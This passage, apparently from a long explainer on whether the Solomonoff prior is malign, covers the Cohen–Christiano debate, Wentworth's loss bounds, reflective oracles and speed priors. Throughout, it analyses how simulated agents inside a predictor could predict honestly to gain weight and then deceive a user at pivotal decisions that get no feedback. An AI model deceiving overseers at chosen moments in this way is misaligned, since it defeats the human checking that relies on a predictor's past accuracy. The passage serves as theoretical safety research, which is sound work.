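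According to Cohen, intelligence does not help here. The agents may discover that the machine's seventh state organises the physics of their whole world, but this gives them no reason to think that most of the machine's writing happens in that state. He thought they would have equally little reason to hope that the output rule would read a conspicuous beacon they built.

Christiano replied that the camera is in a worse position than the agents. None of the $3^{80}$ rules prints what a particular camera records. The camera's data might be magnetised spots on a moving hard drive, and a rule would need many additional states to find and decode them. He therefore considered all the ways of adding an output rule to a given physics and supposed, for illustration, that one in $2^{1000}$ of these rules reads a particular camera and one in $2^{600}$ reads the highest-energy events in the universe.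 If the agents could control those events, they would have an advantage of 400 bits over the camera. They can ignore rules whose output nobody can control, because those rules mostly print noise and soon disagree with the user's record.

He added that the agents can use more than one channel. They can arrange star-sized clumps of matter to spell out the message, build huge numbers of cameras and, in a cellular automaton, control one cell over many consecutive steps. Any rule that reads one of these channels will output the message.

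Cohen also argued from symmetry. For every rule that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely rule writes a 0, so agents who want the next bit to be a 1 don't know which signal to send. Christiano answered that they send the whole record followed by a 1. If the record is 010011, they send 0100111. A rule that swaps the two symbols turns this into 1011000, which disagrees with the record from the first bit, so conditioning on the record removes the program that uses this rule. The agents lose half their weight to rules that swap the symbols, but so does the program that reads the camera. This seems to answer the symmetry argument completely.

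Cohen then conceded that he had overstated the agents' ignorance. If they write a thousand-bit string somewhere in their world, their output becomes a little more likely to contain it. But he still thought their influence would be very small and imprecise.

He also objected that Christiano's agents gamble as sensible agents would not. They pick a channel partly at random and may have only a one per cent chance of carrying out the plan at all. Cohen compared this to buying a pair of shoes with a probability of one per cent, which reduces the expected cost but also the chance of having any shoes. Christiano replied that influence is not proportional to weight. If the agents have a thousand times the weight of the honest program, they hold 99.9 per cent of the total, and if they act only half the time they still hold 99.8 per cent. This reply works only for agents with a large lead. If the agents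 and the honest program had equal weight, acting half the time would reduce the agents' share from a half to a third.

In his strongest argument, Cohen instead compared the agents with a program that prints the same mixture of sequences without them. The agents intend their mixture for many users, so even with a perfect channel they need bits to pick out this user's camera. A program without agents could print the mixture by running many worlds, finding the data behind important decisions, and printing one of those sequences. It would need the same number of bits to pick out the camera, so the comparison depends on whether agents or direct programming can produce the mixture in fewer bits. Cohen estimated both, leaving out a basic overhead that he thought would be the same for each.

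| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate in bits | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The output has not started before they are ready | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They guess a channel that they can control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to print the mixture | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to deviate at a crucial moment | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total with agents | 96 | |
| Direct program without agents | 30 | 18 to 100 |

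By these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter. Cohen later lowered his estimate for guessing the channel to 25 bits, which reduces the difference to 51. The 30 bits for the direct program are hard to believe, even without the overhead, because the program has to recognise a decision and judge its importance in less space than four characters of ordinary text. A world that produces agents needs no code for this, because the agents develop their own views about what is important. But 18 bits is also very little for such a world. Xu's lowest guess, including the output channel, was 80.

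Christiano disputed two parts of the estimate. It assigns 20 bits to the last two steps on the agents' side, which means only about one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior. He found this fraction surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also proposed replacing the first three steps with a program that scans many worlds for the sort of pattern agents would build as a beacon. He thought it extremely likely that such a pattern would be easier to specify than an important decision. Cohen's first impression was that the two would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other, and the exchange ends with him asking why Christiano expected a much larger difference.

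A difference of 15 bits in either direction would be enough to decide whether the agents outweigh the direct program, which Cohen put at 30 bits. Christiano thought that a program that scans for beacons could largely skip the decision to print the mixture, since agents build beacons for that purpose. The agents would then need only the bits for scanning, plus 5 for the decision to deviate. If scanning took 15 bits, their total would be 20, and they would have about a thousand times the weight of the direct program. If it took 45, their total would be 50, and they would have about a millionth of its weight.

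To establish his view, Christiano would have to show that any program that finds important decisions directly can be converted into a shorter one that reads something agents control. He had already challenged Cohen to describe any plausible rule for reading a camera, and promised to find a simpler one that reads bits that agents control. Chaitin's theorem does not rule out comparing rules in this way. But the challenge was about cameras, so it does not cover Cohen's direct program. Christiano would also have to show that enough civilisations want to influence the prior, which he named as his main uncertainty. Cohen would have to describe the direct program in enough detail for others to judge its length, and show that no scan for beacons is much shorter.

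*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests how a conversion in Cohen's favour might go. A program that finds the user directly must specify that the observations come from an intelligent being's sensors and not, for example, from the inside of a star. The post argues that this cannot take many more bits than specifying the agents' laws of physics. Those laws fill a world with intelligent life, so a program that contains them can describe intelligence briefly and use the description to find the user's planet. If this is right, any short program for a world with agents leads to a direct program that is not much longer. The post does not calculate the difference in length or settle which program would be shorter.

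## Whether enough data removes the agents' influence

Nobody has shown whether the shortest host program is shorter than the shortest program that predicts a user's data honestly. If enough data removed the agents' influence in either case, users would not need to know which is shorter. One theorem limits how much worse M can predict than any program in it, however much weight the agents have at the start, which gives some reason to hope that enough data would remove their influence.

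### The guarantee for mixtures

The theorem applies to any mixture, meaning a weighted average of predictors. Suppose predictor i gives a string x the probability $\mu_i(x)$ and has the weight $w_i$, so that the mixture gives x the probability $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. A predictor that gave the actual next bit a probability of p has a log loss of $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is nothing if it was certain of the right bit, 1 bit if p was one half, and about 6.6 bits if p was 0.01. Over a whole record x, the losses add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave x. Sterkenburg then needs only two lines:

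$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x), \text{ because the sum contains this term and no term is negative;}$$

$$\text{therefore} \quad -\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu_i(x) - \log_2 w_i.$$

The mixture's total loss exceeds predictor i's by at most $-\log_2 w_i$. In M, a program of 1,000 bits has weight $2^{-1000}$, so M can lose at most 1,000 bits more than that program. The proof does not depend on where x comes from, so the bound holds for every record, even one from an uncomputable world.

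In a computable world, the bound guarantees that M's predictions become accurate. If a 1,000-bit program prints the user's data without a mistake, its loss is zero, so M's total loss over the infinite future is at most 1,000 bits. M can therefore give the actual next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, and a probability of 0.01 or less at most 150 times. If the world involves chance, so that even the best program can only give probabilities, M's predictions still converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

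### Wentworth's argument

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used this guarantee to argue against the agents' influence in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu had conceded that no method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible worlds, so agents cannot gain influence in all of them. Xu thought this made no practical difference, because agents can predict badly in worlds they don't care about and better in worlds they do. Wentworth replied that the guarantee holds in each computable world separately. With enough data, no program predicts any one of these worlds better than M does, so agents gain nothing by specialising. He concluded that agents have no influence if they print what the user will observe, and lose their weight if they print anything else.

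This is also true of small distortions. Suppose each bit is a 1 with probability 0.7, and an honest program predicts exactly that. The agents want the user to believe 0.6, so the runs of their host program print a 1 with probability 0.6. Per prediction, the host program loses on average

$$0.7 \log_2 \frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.031$$

bits more than the honest program. Even if the agents start with $2^{100}$ times the honest program's weight, a lead of 100 bits, they lose it after about 3,200 predictions.

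Wentworth notes that nobody can compute how much data is enough. The bound depends on the length of the shortest honest program, and any honest program the user knows of gives only an upper limit on that length. Even a user who knew the exact length would not know when the losses would come, because the bound limits only their total. A host program can predict honestly for a very long time before it deviates. No general method can compute when all programs up to a given length have finished deviating, just as none can compute how long to wait for a program to stop.

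*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives a reason to expect the agents' influence to fade anyway. Agents intervene only at pivotal moments, and the post assumes that these moments have short descriptions, which few moments can have. If a pivotal moment must have a description of 20 bits or less, there can be at most about two million of them, or about one in 500,000 of the first trillion observations. Users should eventually learn that they are not in a simulation where someone intervenes. But the post says that this learning is slow and that fear of intervention could affect a user for many years, especially around important decisions.

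The guarantee also limits how often M can give a probability f to an intervention that never comes. Each such false alarm adds at least $-\log_2(1-f)$ bits to the user's loss. If an honest program of 1,000 bits exists, M can raise at most 1,000 false alarms with a probability of one half, or about 69,000 with one per cent. This limit applies to M as a whole, however many programs contribute to the false alarms, so the agents in Wei Dai's version of the attack cannot escape it by replacing used reconstructions with fresh ones.

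### Worlds that react to the predictor

Wentworth acknowledged that, because M is uncomputable, the guarantee of accuracy does not cover a world that contains the exact predictor or reacts to its output. One of his examples is AIXI, whose future observations depend on its actions. Another is a world that contains a copy of the predictor and always produces the outcome to which the copy assigns the lower probability.

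The second example is less damaging than it looks, since M is inaccurate in that world only because no program is accurate. M loses at least one bit per prediction there. A program that treats the data as coin flips loses exactly one bit per prediction, and the bound on extra loss, which holds for every record, means that M can lose only a fixed number of bits more than that program in total. M's probability for the actual outcome must therefore approach one half. No other program can do much better than the coin-flip program, because M would then have to do better as well.

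Self-fulfilling forecasts, which Wentworth also mentions, are a bigger problem. Suppose a user asks whether a bank will fail, and the agents make M predict that it will. The user publishes the forecast, depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The host program printed the right bit, so it loses no weight. The bound compares predictions with what happened, regardless of what would have happened after a different prediction. This problem does not depend on uncomputability, since a published forecast from an ordinary computer can also start a bank run.

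Wentworth concluded that M is dangerous only in particular environments. He expected the danger to disappear once researchers have a better theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict. Christiano did not see how such a theory would remove the danger. He suspected the same problem would arise if the user had a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that may also consult it. He also thought someone who estimates features of M by mathematical reasoning would be vulnerable even in a computable world.

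### Decisions without feedback

Christiano's main reply to Wentworth assumes that the user gets no feedback on some important decisions and that the agents can recognise those decisions. It does not depend on what kind of world the user lives in. Under these assumptions, the agents can predict honestly the rest of the time and deviate only on those decisions, where no program loses weight for a wrong prediction because the true outcome never enters the user's record. Christiano agreed that the agents would not matter if users got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

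Feedback may also come too late. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who use the universal prior to predict what a human in a sealed room will produce after a year of thinking. The predictor receives the real answer when the year is over, but by then anyone who acted on the prediction immediately may have made an irreversible mistake.

A false prediction can also keep people from collecting the data that would disprove it. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* pointed out that a program with goals could make false predictions about options that the user is unlikely to choose. If M predicts that a harmless medicine is deadly, nobody takes it, so the data never include evidence that the prediction was wrong.

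A single deviation can do great damage even when feedback arrives immediately. Suppose an honest program has 1,000 bits and a host program has 900, and both have printed everything the user has observed. Suppose also that the other programs that fit the record have negligible weight. The host program then has

$$\frac{2^{-900}}{2^{-1000}} = 2^{100}$$

times the weight of the honest one, or about $10^{30}$ times. This ratio stays the same for as long as the two programs agree, so another thousand years of data would not change it. At an important decision, the host program prints a 1 and the honest program prints a 0. The true bit is 0. M gave it a probability of only about $2^{-100}$, so the user loses about 100 bits.

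| Stage | Total weight that fits the record | User's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 1 | 0 bits |
| Only the two programs are left | about $2^{-900}$ | about 900 bits |
| The host program has deviated | $2^{-1000}$ | 1,000 bits |
| Any later time | $2^{-1000}$ | 1,000 bits |

The guarantee allowed the user to lose up to 1,000 bits, so the deviation does not violate it. Afterwards the host program has no weight, and the user predicts perfectly forever. Wentworth is therefore right about the long run in this case. But if the agents' prediction led the user to run a program that serves the agents, better predictions afterwards may not help.

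Agents can also use their lead for several decisions if their host program reads random bits from its input. If they deviate in 99.9 per cent of its runs, M gives the false bit a probability of about 0.999, and the user loses about 10 bits. The runs without the deviation still match the data, so the agents keep some influence. Each such deviation reduces their lead of 100 bits by about 10 bits, so they can do this about ten times. If they deviate in only half of the runs, each decision reduces their lead by one bit, and it lasts for about 100 decisions.

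A user cannot foresee this from the predictor's past accuracy, because 100 bits of extra loss spread over a record of a billion bits is only a ten-millionth of a bit per prediction. The critic of time-limited mixtures who commented on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* noted that programs with goals can choose carefully when to be wrong, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why bounds on prediction error would rule out such programs.

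Log loss does not measure how much a prediction matters. A loss of 100 bits counts the same whether M was wrong about one dark pixel in a photograph or about a decision that affects everyone alive. The bound therefore limits how often M can be badly wrong, but not how much harm one error can do.

Wentworth liked Christiano's emphasis on feedback but did not think catastrophes were central. He thought it mattered more whether users can tell which decision is correct. If they can, they can include such decisions in the training data, and any program that deviates on them loses its weight before anyone relies on it. One reply in the same thread was that users must also know which inputs would cause a deviation, because otherwise they will first meet those inputs in real use, where one error may be fatal.

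Users might instead decline to act when the programs that fit their data disagree. Kosoy suggested confidence thresholds of this kind, but Christiano answered that they fail once the agents hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight. To keep the agents below that share, the honest program's weight would have to be within about 30 bits of theirs, and in the example it is 100 bits behind. A user could set the threshold low enough to count the honest program, but would then also count vast numbers of other programs with tiny weights, some of which would contradict almost any prediction. Kosoy likewise said that a system that pauses at every small conflict would in practice always pause.

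### Mixtures with fewer programs

A computable approximation that averages the predictions of a fixed set of time-limited programs has the same guarantee, but only relative to the programs in that set. An honest program that computes the user's whole world will be too slow to be included, and the faster honest programs in the set will probably be less accurate.

In that case, more data could increase the agents' influence. Suppose a host program fits within the time budget and loses 0.01 bits less per prediction than the best honest program in the mixture. After 100,000 predictions, its total loss is 1,000 bits lower. The guarantee still holds, but it now means that the user will predict nearly as well as the host program, which doesn't protect against the agents. This assumes that a host program can be fast enough to stay in the mixture and still predict better than the honest programs.

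The guarantee can fail if the user raises the time budget as the record grows. Suppose the 1,000-bit honest program is in the mixture from the start and all its early rivals have dropped out. A larger budget then admits a 900-bit host program that fits the whole record but was too slow for the old budget. It enters with $2^{100}$ times the honest program's weight and deviates at the next important decision, and the user loses about 100 bits. If later increases admit fifty such programs, one after another, the user loses about 5,000 bits, whereas the limit for a fixed mixture is 1,000. This cannot happen with the exact prior, because all fifty programs are in the sum from the beginning and the losses from their deviations count toward the same limit.

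The user can restore the limit by giving new programs no credit for bits they did not predict in time. A 900-bit host program then enters with a share of $2^{-900}$ and can gain weight only by predicting better than the programs already in the mixture. The same rule applies to an honest program that was too slow to be included from the start, which enters with a share of only $2^{-1000}$.

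## When the predictor and the agents model each other

Simulated agents cannot calculate the universal prior, but many accounts of Christiano's argument are written as if they could. A commenter who defended the argument against nostalgebraist said this might be harmless, because competent agents would build the best approximation they could, and a theorist who does not know its details can assume it is a good one. If so, the difference between the approximation and M would require only small corrections to the argument.

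### Programs that can look up M

Taken literally, the assumption changes the prior. If every program could look up any value of M to as many digits as it needed, one of these programs could run Putnam's procedure against M. Each bit it printed would reduce the probability M assigns to the printed string by at least half.

M₁ is the mixture over all programs that can look up M, weighted by length as before. If the program above is 100 bits long, M₁ gives any string the program prints a probability of at least $2^{-100}$. Once the program has printed 200 bits, M gives that string a probability of at most $2^{-200}$. M₁'s probability is then at least $2^{100}$ times as large, and the factor keeps growing as the program prints more.

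Nostalgebraist's mismatch therefore recurs at the next level. Agents who could look up M would live in programs that count toward M₁, which they could not calculate, just as ordinary agents cannot calculate M. Letting the programs look up M₁ produces another prior, M₂, with the same problem. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that this happens with every deterministic oracle, meaning one that always answers the same question the same way. A stronger oracle makes the old mixture's predictions computable, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the new mixture cannot be computed even with that oracle.

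### Whether small errors stay small

In a second objection, Nostalgebraist compared the idealisation to a known hazard in applied mathematics. People often simplify a problem by dropping a small term, which usually does little harm. For example, $x^2 + 0.001x = 1$ has solutions of about 0.9995 and −1.0005, and dropping the small term changes them to 1 and −1. But $0.001x^2 + x = 1$ has solutions of about 0.999 and −1001, and dropping the small term leaves only the solution 1. If the term is a thousand times smaller, the simplified equation still misses the second solution, which is now about minus a million. Mathematicians call cases like this singular perturbation problems. Nostalgebraist's example was the thin layer of slow air along an aeroplane's wing, which takes up almost no space but largely determines how the wing behaves.

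He suspected that the agents' approximation of M was a small term of this kind. If agents could consult M exactly, M would be the same inside the programs as outside, and one would look for self-consistent values. If they can only approximate M, their approximation has to cover programs whose agents use a cruder approximation, which in turn covers programs whose agents use a still cruder one, and so on. The outermost prediction depends on this whole series, and nostalgebraist did not know whether the series converges. He added that the error cannot be made as small as one likes, since no program can approximate M to a known precision.

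The commenter agreed that Christiano's argument would fail if the problem were singular, but thought it probably was not. A chess program has to consider what its opponent will do, which depends on what the opponent expects the program to do. Many game-playing programs cut this reasoning short by assuming that both sides move at random after a certain point, and the commenter said that this works quite well. Similar methods usually succeed in games where both players move at once, even though the players' reasoning about each other has no natural end in those games.

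Which of them is right depends on how strongly each layer reacts to the one below. Suppose a world prints a 1 with a probability that depends on p, the probability that a predictor gave to a 1. A modeller follows this dependence down through several layers, then stops and guesses that p is 0. In one world, the probability of a 1 is 0.9 − 0.4p. A second world prints the bit that the predictor rated less likely, and a third prints the one it rated more likely.

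| Layers above the guess | Mild reaction (0.9 − 0.4p) | Opposite of the prediction | Copy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.649 | 1 | 0 |

With the mild reaction, each layer multiplies the error by 0.4, so after ten layers about a ten-thousandth of it is left and the bad guess no longer matters. Chess is probably like this, because a strong position tends to win even when both sides play badly. In the world that does the opposite, the answer depends on whether the number of layers is odd or even, and a deeper model is no better than a shallow one. In the copying world, the guess passes through every layer unchanged.

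The universal prior could produce any of these reactions. A user who acts only when a probability exceeds one half will act at 0.5001 but not at 0.4999, so a tiny error deep in the chain of mutual predictions could reverse the decision at the top. Success at chess is therefore weak evidence about such users.

### Reflective oracles

Asking for predictions that are consistent with their own effects avoids the series of layers. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a device that provides such predictions. Unlike a halting oracle, it can answer questions about machines that use it.

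The machines in question can flip coins, so each returns 1 with some probability. A question to the oracle consists of a machine T and a fraction p, and asks whether T returns 1 with a probability greater than p. For machines that always finish and return 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if

$$P(T = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it always answers yes}, \qquad P(T = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it always answers no}.$$

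If the probability is exactly p, both answers are acceptable and the oracle may choose at random. A machine can estimate another machine's probability by asking the oracle first about one half, then about one quarter or three quarters, and so on. After ten questions, the estimate is accurate to within about a thousandth.

Some machines may run forever without returning anything. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.2 between the two bits, so it may treat the machine's probability of returning 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

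The definition is circular, so it is not obvious that any oracle satisfies it. An oracle can be described by a table that gives, for every question, the probability that it answers yes. The table determines how all the machines behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this process, meaning a table whose answers are correct for the behaviour they produce.

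For a single question, a picture shows why a fixed point exists. The picture is a square with the probability of answering yes along the bottom and the correct probability of yes up the side. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must cross the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, and a crossing is a fixed point. The correct answer jumps between no and yes as the machine's probability passes p, so the curve might jump over the diagonal there. But any answer is acceptable when the machine's probability is exactly p, so a vertical line fills the gap. Fallenstein et al. extend this reasoning to infinitely many questions with a general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to prove that games have equilibria.

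Randomness defeats the diagonal argument. Suppose a contrary machine queries whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A copying machine makes the same query about itself but returns 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Probability that the oracle answers yes | Contrary machine returns 1 with probability | Correct answer | Copying machine returns 1 with probability | Correct answer |
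|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | no |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | yes | 1/4 | no |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | either | 1/2 | either |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | no | 3/4 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | yes |

For the contrary machine, only the middle row is consistent. Every reflective oracle must answer the machine's question at random with equal probabilities, so the machine returns 1 half the time. For the copying machine, the top, middle and bottom rows are all consistent. A more thorough copying machine could narrow down its own probability of returning 1 and then return 1 with that probability. Every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point for this machine.

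The definition does not single out any of these fixed points. The existence theorem in *Reflective Oracles* also lets one set the answers to some questions in advance and still find correct answers to all the others. Since the copying machines query the oracle only about themselves, each of their fixed points can be extended to a complete reflective oracle.

The same is true of games. If players choose their actions by consulting a reflective oracle about the consequences, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own action. The contrary machine corresponds to a game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Its only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. The copying machine resembles a game in which two drivers each choose a side of the road, which has an equilibrium where both keep left and another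 where both keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

### Whether a message can pass through the loop

Another commenter under nostalgebraist's post thought that with reflective oracles, the agents could send only noise. Agents who can foresee the effects of their own message can do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, as in the grandfather paradox, and the oracle can then stay consistent only by answering at random. If they try to do what it predicts instead, there are many fixed points, and the agents can't know which one the oracle will pick.

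The defender of Christiano's argument replied that fixed points can carry a great deal of information. If there are $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two are fixed points, then knowing that one of the two will happen conveys

$$\log_2 \frac{2^{100}}{2} = 99 \text{ bits.}$$

The sceptic answered that the oracle can predict only what does not depend on its own answers, and the agents' message does depend on them. The defender disagreed, because in ordinary games each player's action depends on the other's, yet an equilibrium may narrow down what both will do. For example, two competing shops each set their price in response to the other's, but there may be only one pair of prices at which neither wants to change.

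The defender seems right that dependence alone does not produce noise. Even a contrary machine need not return each bit half the time. If it returns 0 when told that its probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.9, and returns 1 otherwise, the only fixed point is 0.9, so someone who predicts a 1 will usually be right. But the figure of 99 bits may overstate the agents' influence. Their message is the user's record followed by the bit that they hope will change a decision. If the two fixed points are the record followed by a 0 and the record followed by a 1, the 99 bits cover what the user has already observed, and the remaining bit is the one the agents wanted to control.

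No loop arises if the agents' whole share of the weight belongs to a single world. The agents then know that printing a 1 raises the user's probability of a 1, say from 0.3 to 0.5, so they can print it without first predicting their own output.

If ten worlds divide this share equally, each holding 2 per cent of the weight, the reasoning becomes circular, because each world's best choice depends on what the others do. In this example, the user acts if the probability of a 1 is above 0.4, and the true bit is a 0. The agents in every world want the user to act, and value this more than their world's weight, which is lost if it prints a 1. If k worlds print a 1, the probability is 0.3 + 0.02k, so at least six must do so. It is an equilibrium for no world to print a 1, because one world gains nothing by doing so alone. It is also an equilibrium for exactly six to print a 1, because each of the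 six is needed and the agents in the other four have no reason to join. Six worlds can be chosen from ten in 210 ways, so there are 211 equilibria, leaving aside those in which worlds choose at random, and the user is deceived in all but one.

The theorem about equilibria implies that there are reflective oracles under which the user is deceived and others under which all ten worlds are honest. Assuming that everyone has a reflective oracle therefore makes the situation consistent but does not determine its outcome.

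### Solomonoff's method with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein et al. (2015) suggested that a reflective oracle could allow a Solomonoff-style predictor to be part of the world it predicts. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) worked out the details. Each hypothesis is a machine that reads the data so far, may consult the oracle, and returns the next bit. If a machine loses some probability by running forever, the oracle divides that probability between the two possible next bits, so every hypothesis gives probabilities that add up to one. The predictor, written ξ, is a mixture of these hypotheses that gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

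The hypotheses in this mixture, unlike those in M, can use the mixture's own predictions. A machine with the oracle can calculate ξ to any precision, so ξ is itself one of the hypotheses. The usual guarantee for mixtures also holds for worlds that contain the predictor.

Putnam's procedure no longer defeats the predictor. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether ξ gives the next bit a probability above one half of being 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whenever that probability is not exactly one half, ξ's prediction is wrong by at least one half. But the machine is one of ξ's hypotheses, so ξ's squared errors have a finite expected total, and this can happen only a limited number of times. After that, the probability must be exactly one half, and the machine's bits are random.

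Leike and colleagues also prove that such an oracle can be limit-computable. Their program lists all questions. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k questions a probability of answering yes, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs the machines for k steps to check for conflicts. If it finds one, it goes back and changes earlier probabilities. Each stage has finitely many choices, so every probability converges.

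This puts the new predictor at the same level of uncomputability as M's predictions. A reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer to a question about the machine itself, and then deterministically do the opposite. But reflective oracles are still uncomputable, so agents in an ordinary program cannot consult one. Results about reflective oracles apply to worlds whose laws include such an oracle.

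Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended the construction from bits to larger alphabets in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They point out that finding a machine's probability through the oracle requires only the machine's description, without running the machine. The slowdown nostalgebraist found when a simulation contains its simulators therefore does not arise.

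*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an oracle designed for AI systems that predict one another. This oracle is the closest to the idealisation in Christiano's argument. It answers questions about the mixture instead of about single machines, such as whether the mixture gives a 1 a probability greater than p after certain data. The machines in the mixture can query the oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists. So it is coherent to suppose that simulated agents consult the prior they help determine, provided that the prior is not M.

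The proof requires a limit on how many questions a machine can ask the oracle. Before printing each bit, the machine must calculate a number without the oracle's help, and it may then ask at most that many questions. Agents under this restriction can plan a fixed number of steps ahead, but they cannot plan optimally over an unlimited future as agents with reflective oracles can.

### What the guarantees say about biased predictions

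Kusum's work from 2026 strengthens the guarantee for ξ in a way that bears on the agents. Suppose that every second bit of the data repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. M can fail to learn this rule. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane used M's own predictions to choose the free bits so that M keeps doubting the repeated ones. (They also showed that the rescaled version of M does learn such rules.)

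The predictor with a reflective oracle learns the rule, and Kusum gives a bound on what the learning costs. Consider a hypothesis that follows the rule for the repeated bits and copies ξ for all the others. It belongs to the mixture, because hypotheses may use the predictions of ξ. On the free bits, the hypothesis and ξ perform equally well, so the guarantee limits the loss on the repeated bits alone:

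$$\sum_{\text{repeated bits}} -\log_2 \xi(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}) \le k,$$

where k is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus a constant. If k is 50, ξ can give a repeated bit a probability of one half or less at most 50 times, even if an adversary chooses the free bits.

An honest rival to the agents would therefore not have to reproduce the user's whole record. A rule that correctly predicts whether medicines are harmful would limit how often agents could deceive the user about medicines, even if no program could predict the rest of the record. But, like the guarantee for M, this limit would not prevent a single disastrous error. The same limitation applies to another of Kusum's results, that among many predictions of about 70 per cent, the predicted events happen about 70 per cent of the time. This result rules out a permanent bias but not one that appears at a few chosen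 moments.

Copying also helps the agents. Suppose a machine with the oracle contains agents and shows them the user's record. They could copy ξ until an important decision and then predict a 1 with certainty. They would not have to simulate the user or guess any of the record, which were their hardest tasks when the user had M. But if this hypothesis takes 60 bits to describe, it starts with about $2^{-60}$ of the weight and still has that share at the decision, because it has predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture. To gain a large share, the agents must predict the record better than ξ does, so the outcome still depends on whether they can describe the record in fewer bits than their honest rivals.

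In his reply to Wentworth, Christiano similarly suspected that the problem of biased priors would remain if the user had a reflective oracle. The oracle removes the contradictions that arise when the predictor and the agents model each other, but nothing in its definition makes honest hypotheses shorter than those with agents.

An example from Leike and his co-authors shows that a reflective oracle does not protect a user from a badly biased prior. Two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. The first wins a round if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each player's prior makes them almost certain that they would never win again if they changed strategy, so neither tries it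 or learns that the prior is wrong. Leike and his co-authors chose the prior weights to create this bias, whereas Christiano's agents would have to gain weight by predicting accurately.

Fallenstein and colleagues study rational choice and games, and Kusum studies what the predictor can learn. Neither set out to test Christiano's suspicion. The two commenters who disagreed about noise both ended up asking for a mathematical model, though the sceptic expected that any model in which messages get through would need "heroic assumptions". The model would need to specify the lengths of the agents' hypotheses and the honest ones, what the agents want, and which fixed point the oracle selects. In the example with ten worlds, the choice of fixed point alone determines whether the user is deceived.

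## Which computable approximations simulated agents could influence

No program can compute a reflective oracle, so anyone using an actual machine has to use a computable approximation. Nostalgebraist thinks the agents could not influence such users, because he expects a practical approximation to favour fast programs over those that compute whole worlds.

The commenter who defended Christiano's argument answered that one could define a computable prior over a finite set of programs that all finish, including some whose worlds contain clever agents. Computability alone therefore doesn't exclude such agents. The commenter also denied that every method of prediction favours fast computations, citing theories of physics as a counterexample. Physicists accept quantum mechanics even though, as far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer could exactly simulate a few hundred interacting particles.

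The agents' influence depends on how the approximation treats running time, and a fixed time budget limits it most. If the user runs each program for $10^{15}$ steps, a host program that needs $10^{60}$ steps to print the record contributes nothing, however short it is. Nostalgebraist is right about such a program. A world whose inhabitants were ready within $10^{14}$ steps could still contribute, although they would not have time to simulate the user's whole calculation. Nobody knows the smallest number of steps in which intelligent life can arise, but $10^{15}$ steps are only enough to update a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells a billion times.

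### Speed priors

A speed prior penalizes programs for their running time without limiting it. Schmidhuber (2002) introduced the idea in *The Speed Prior* because M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. *The New AI*, a later summary of his work, states the underlying principle that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps should be at most inversely proportional to t.

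Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a version that divides each program's weight by t(p, x), the number of steps that program p takes to print x:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Doubling the running time therefore penalizes a program as much as one extra bit of length, so the penalty for running t steps is log₂ t bits. That is about 40 bits for a trillion steps and only about 199 bits for $10^{60}$ steps.

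A hypothetical example illustrates how little this may matter. It compares a host program with a direct predictor, which is a program that predicts the same record without any agents.

| | Host program | Direct predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 200 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Running time | $10^{60}$ steps | $10^{12}$ steps |
| Cost of the running time | 199 bits | 40 bits |
| Total cost | 399 bits | 5,040 bits |
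| Total cost if length counts twice | 599 bits | 10,040 bits |

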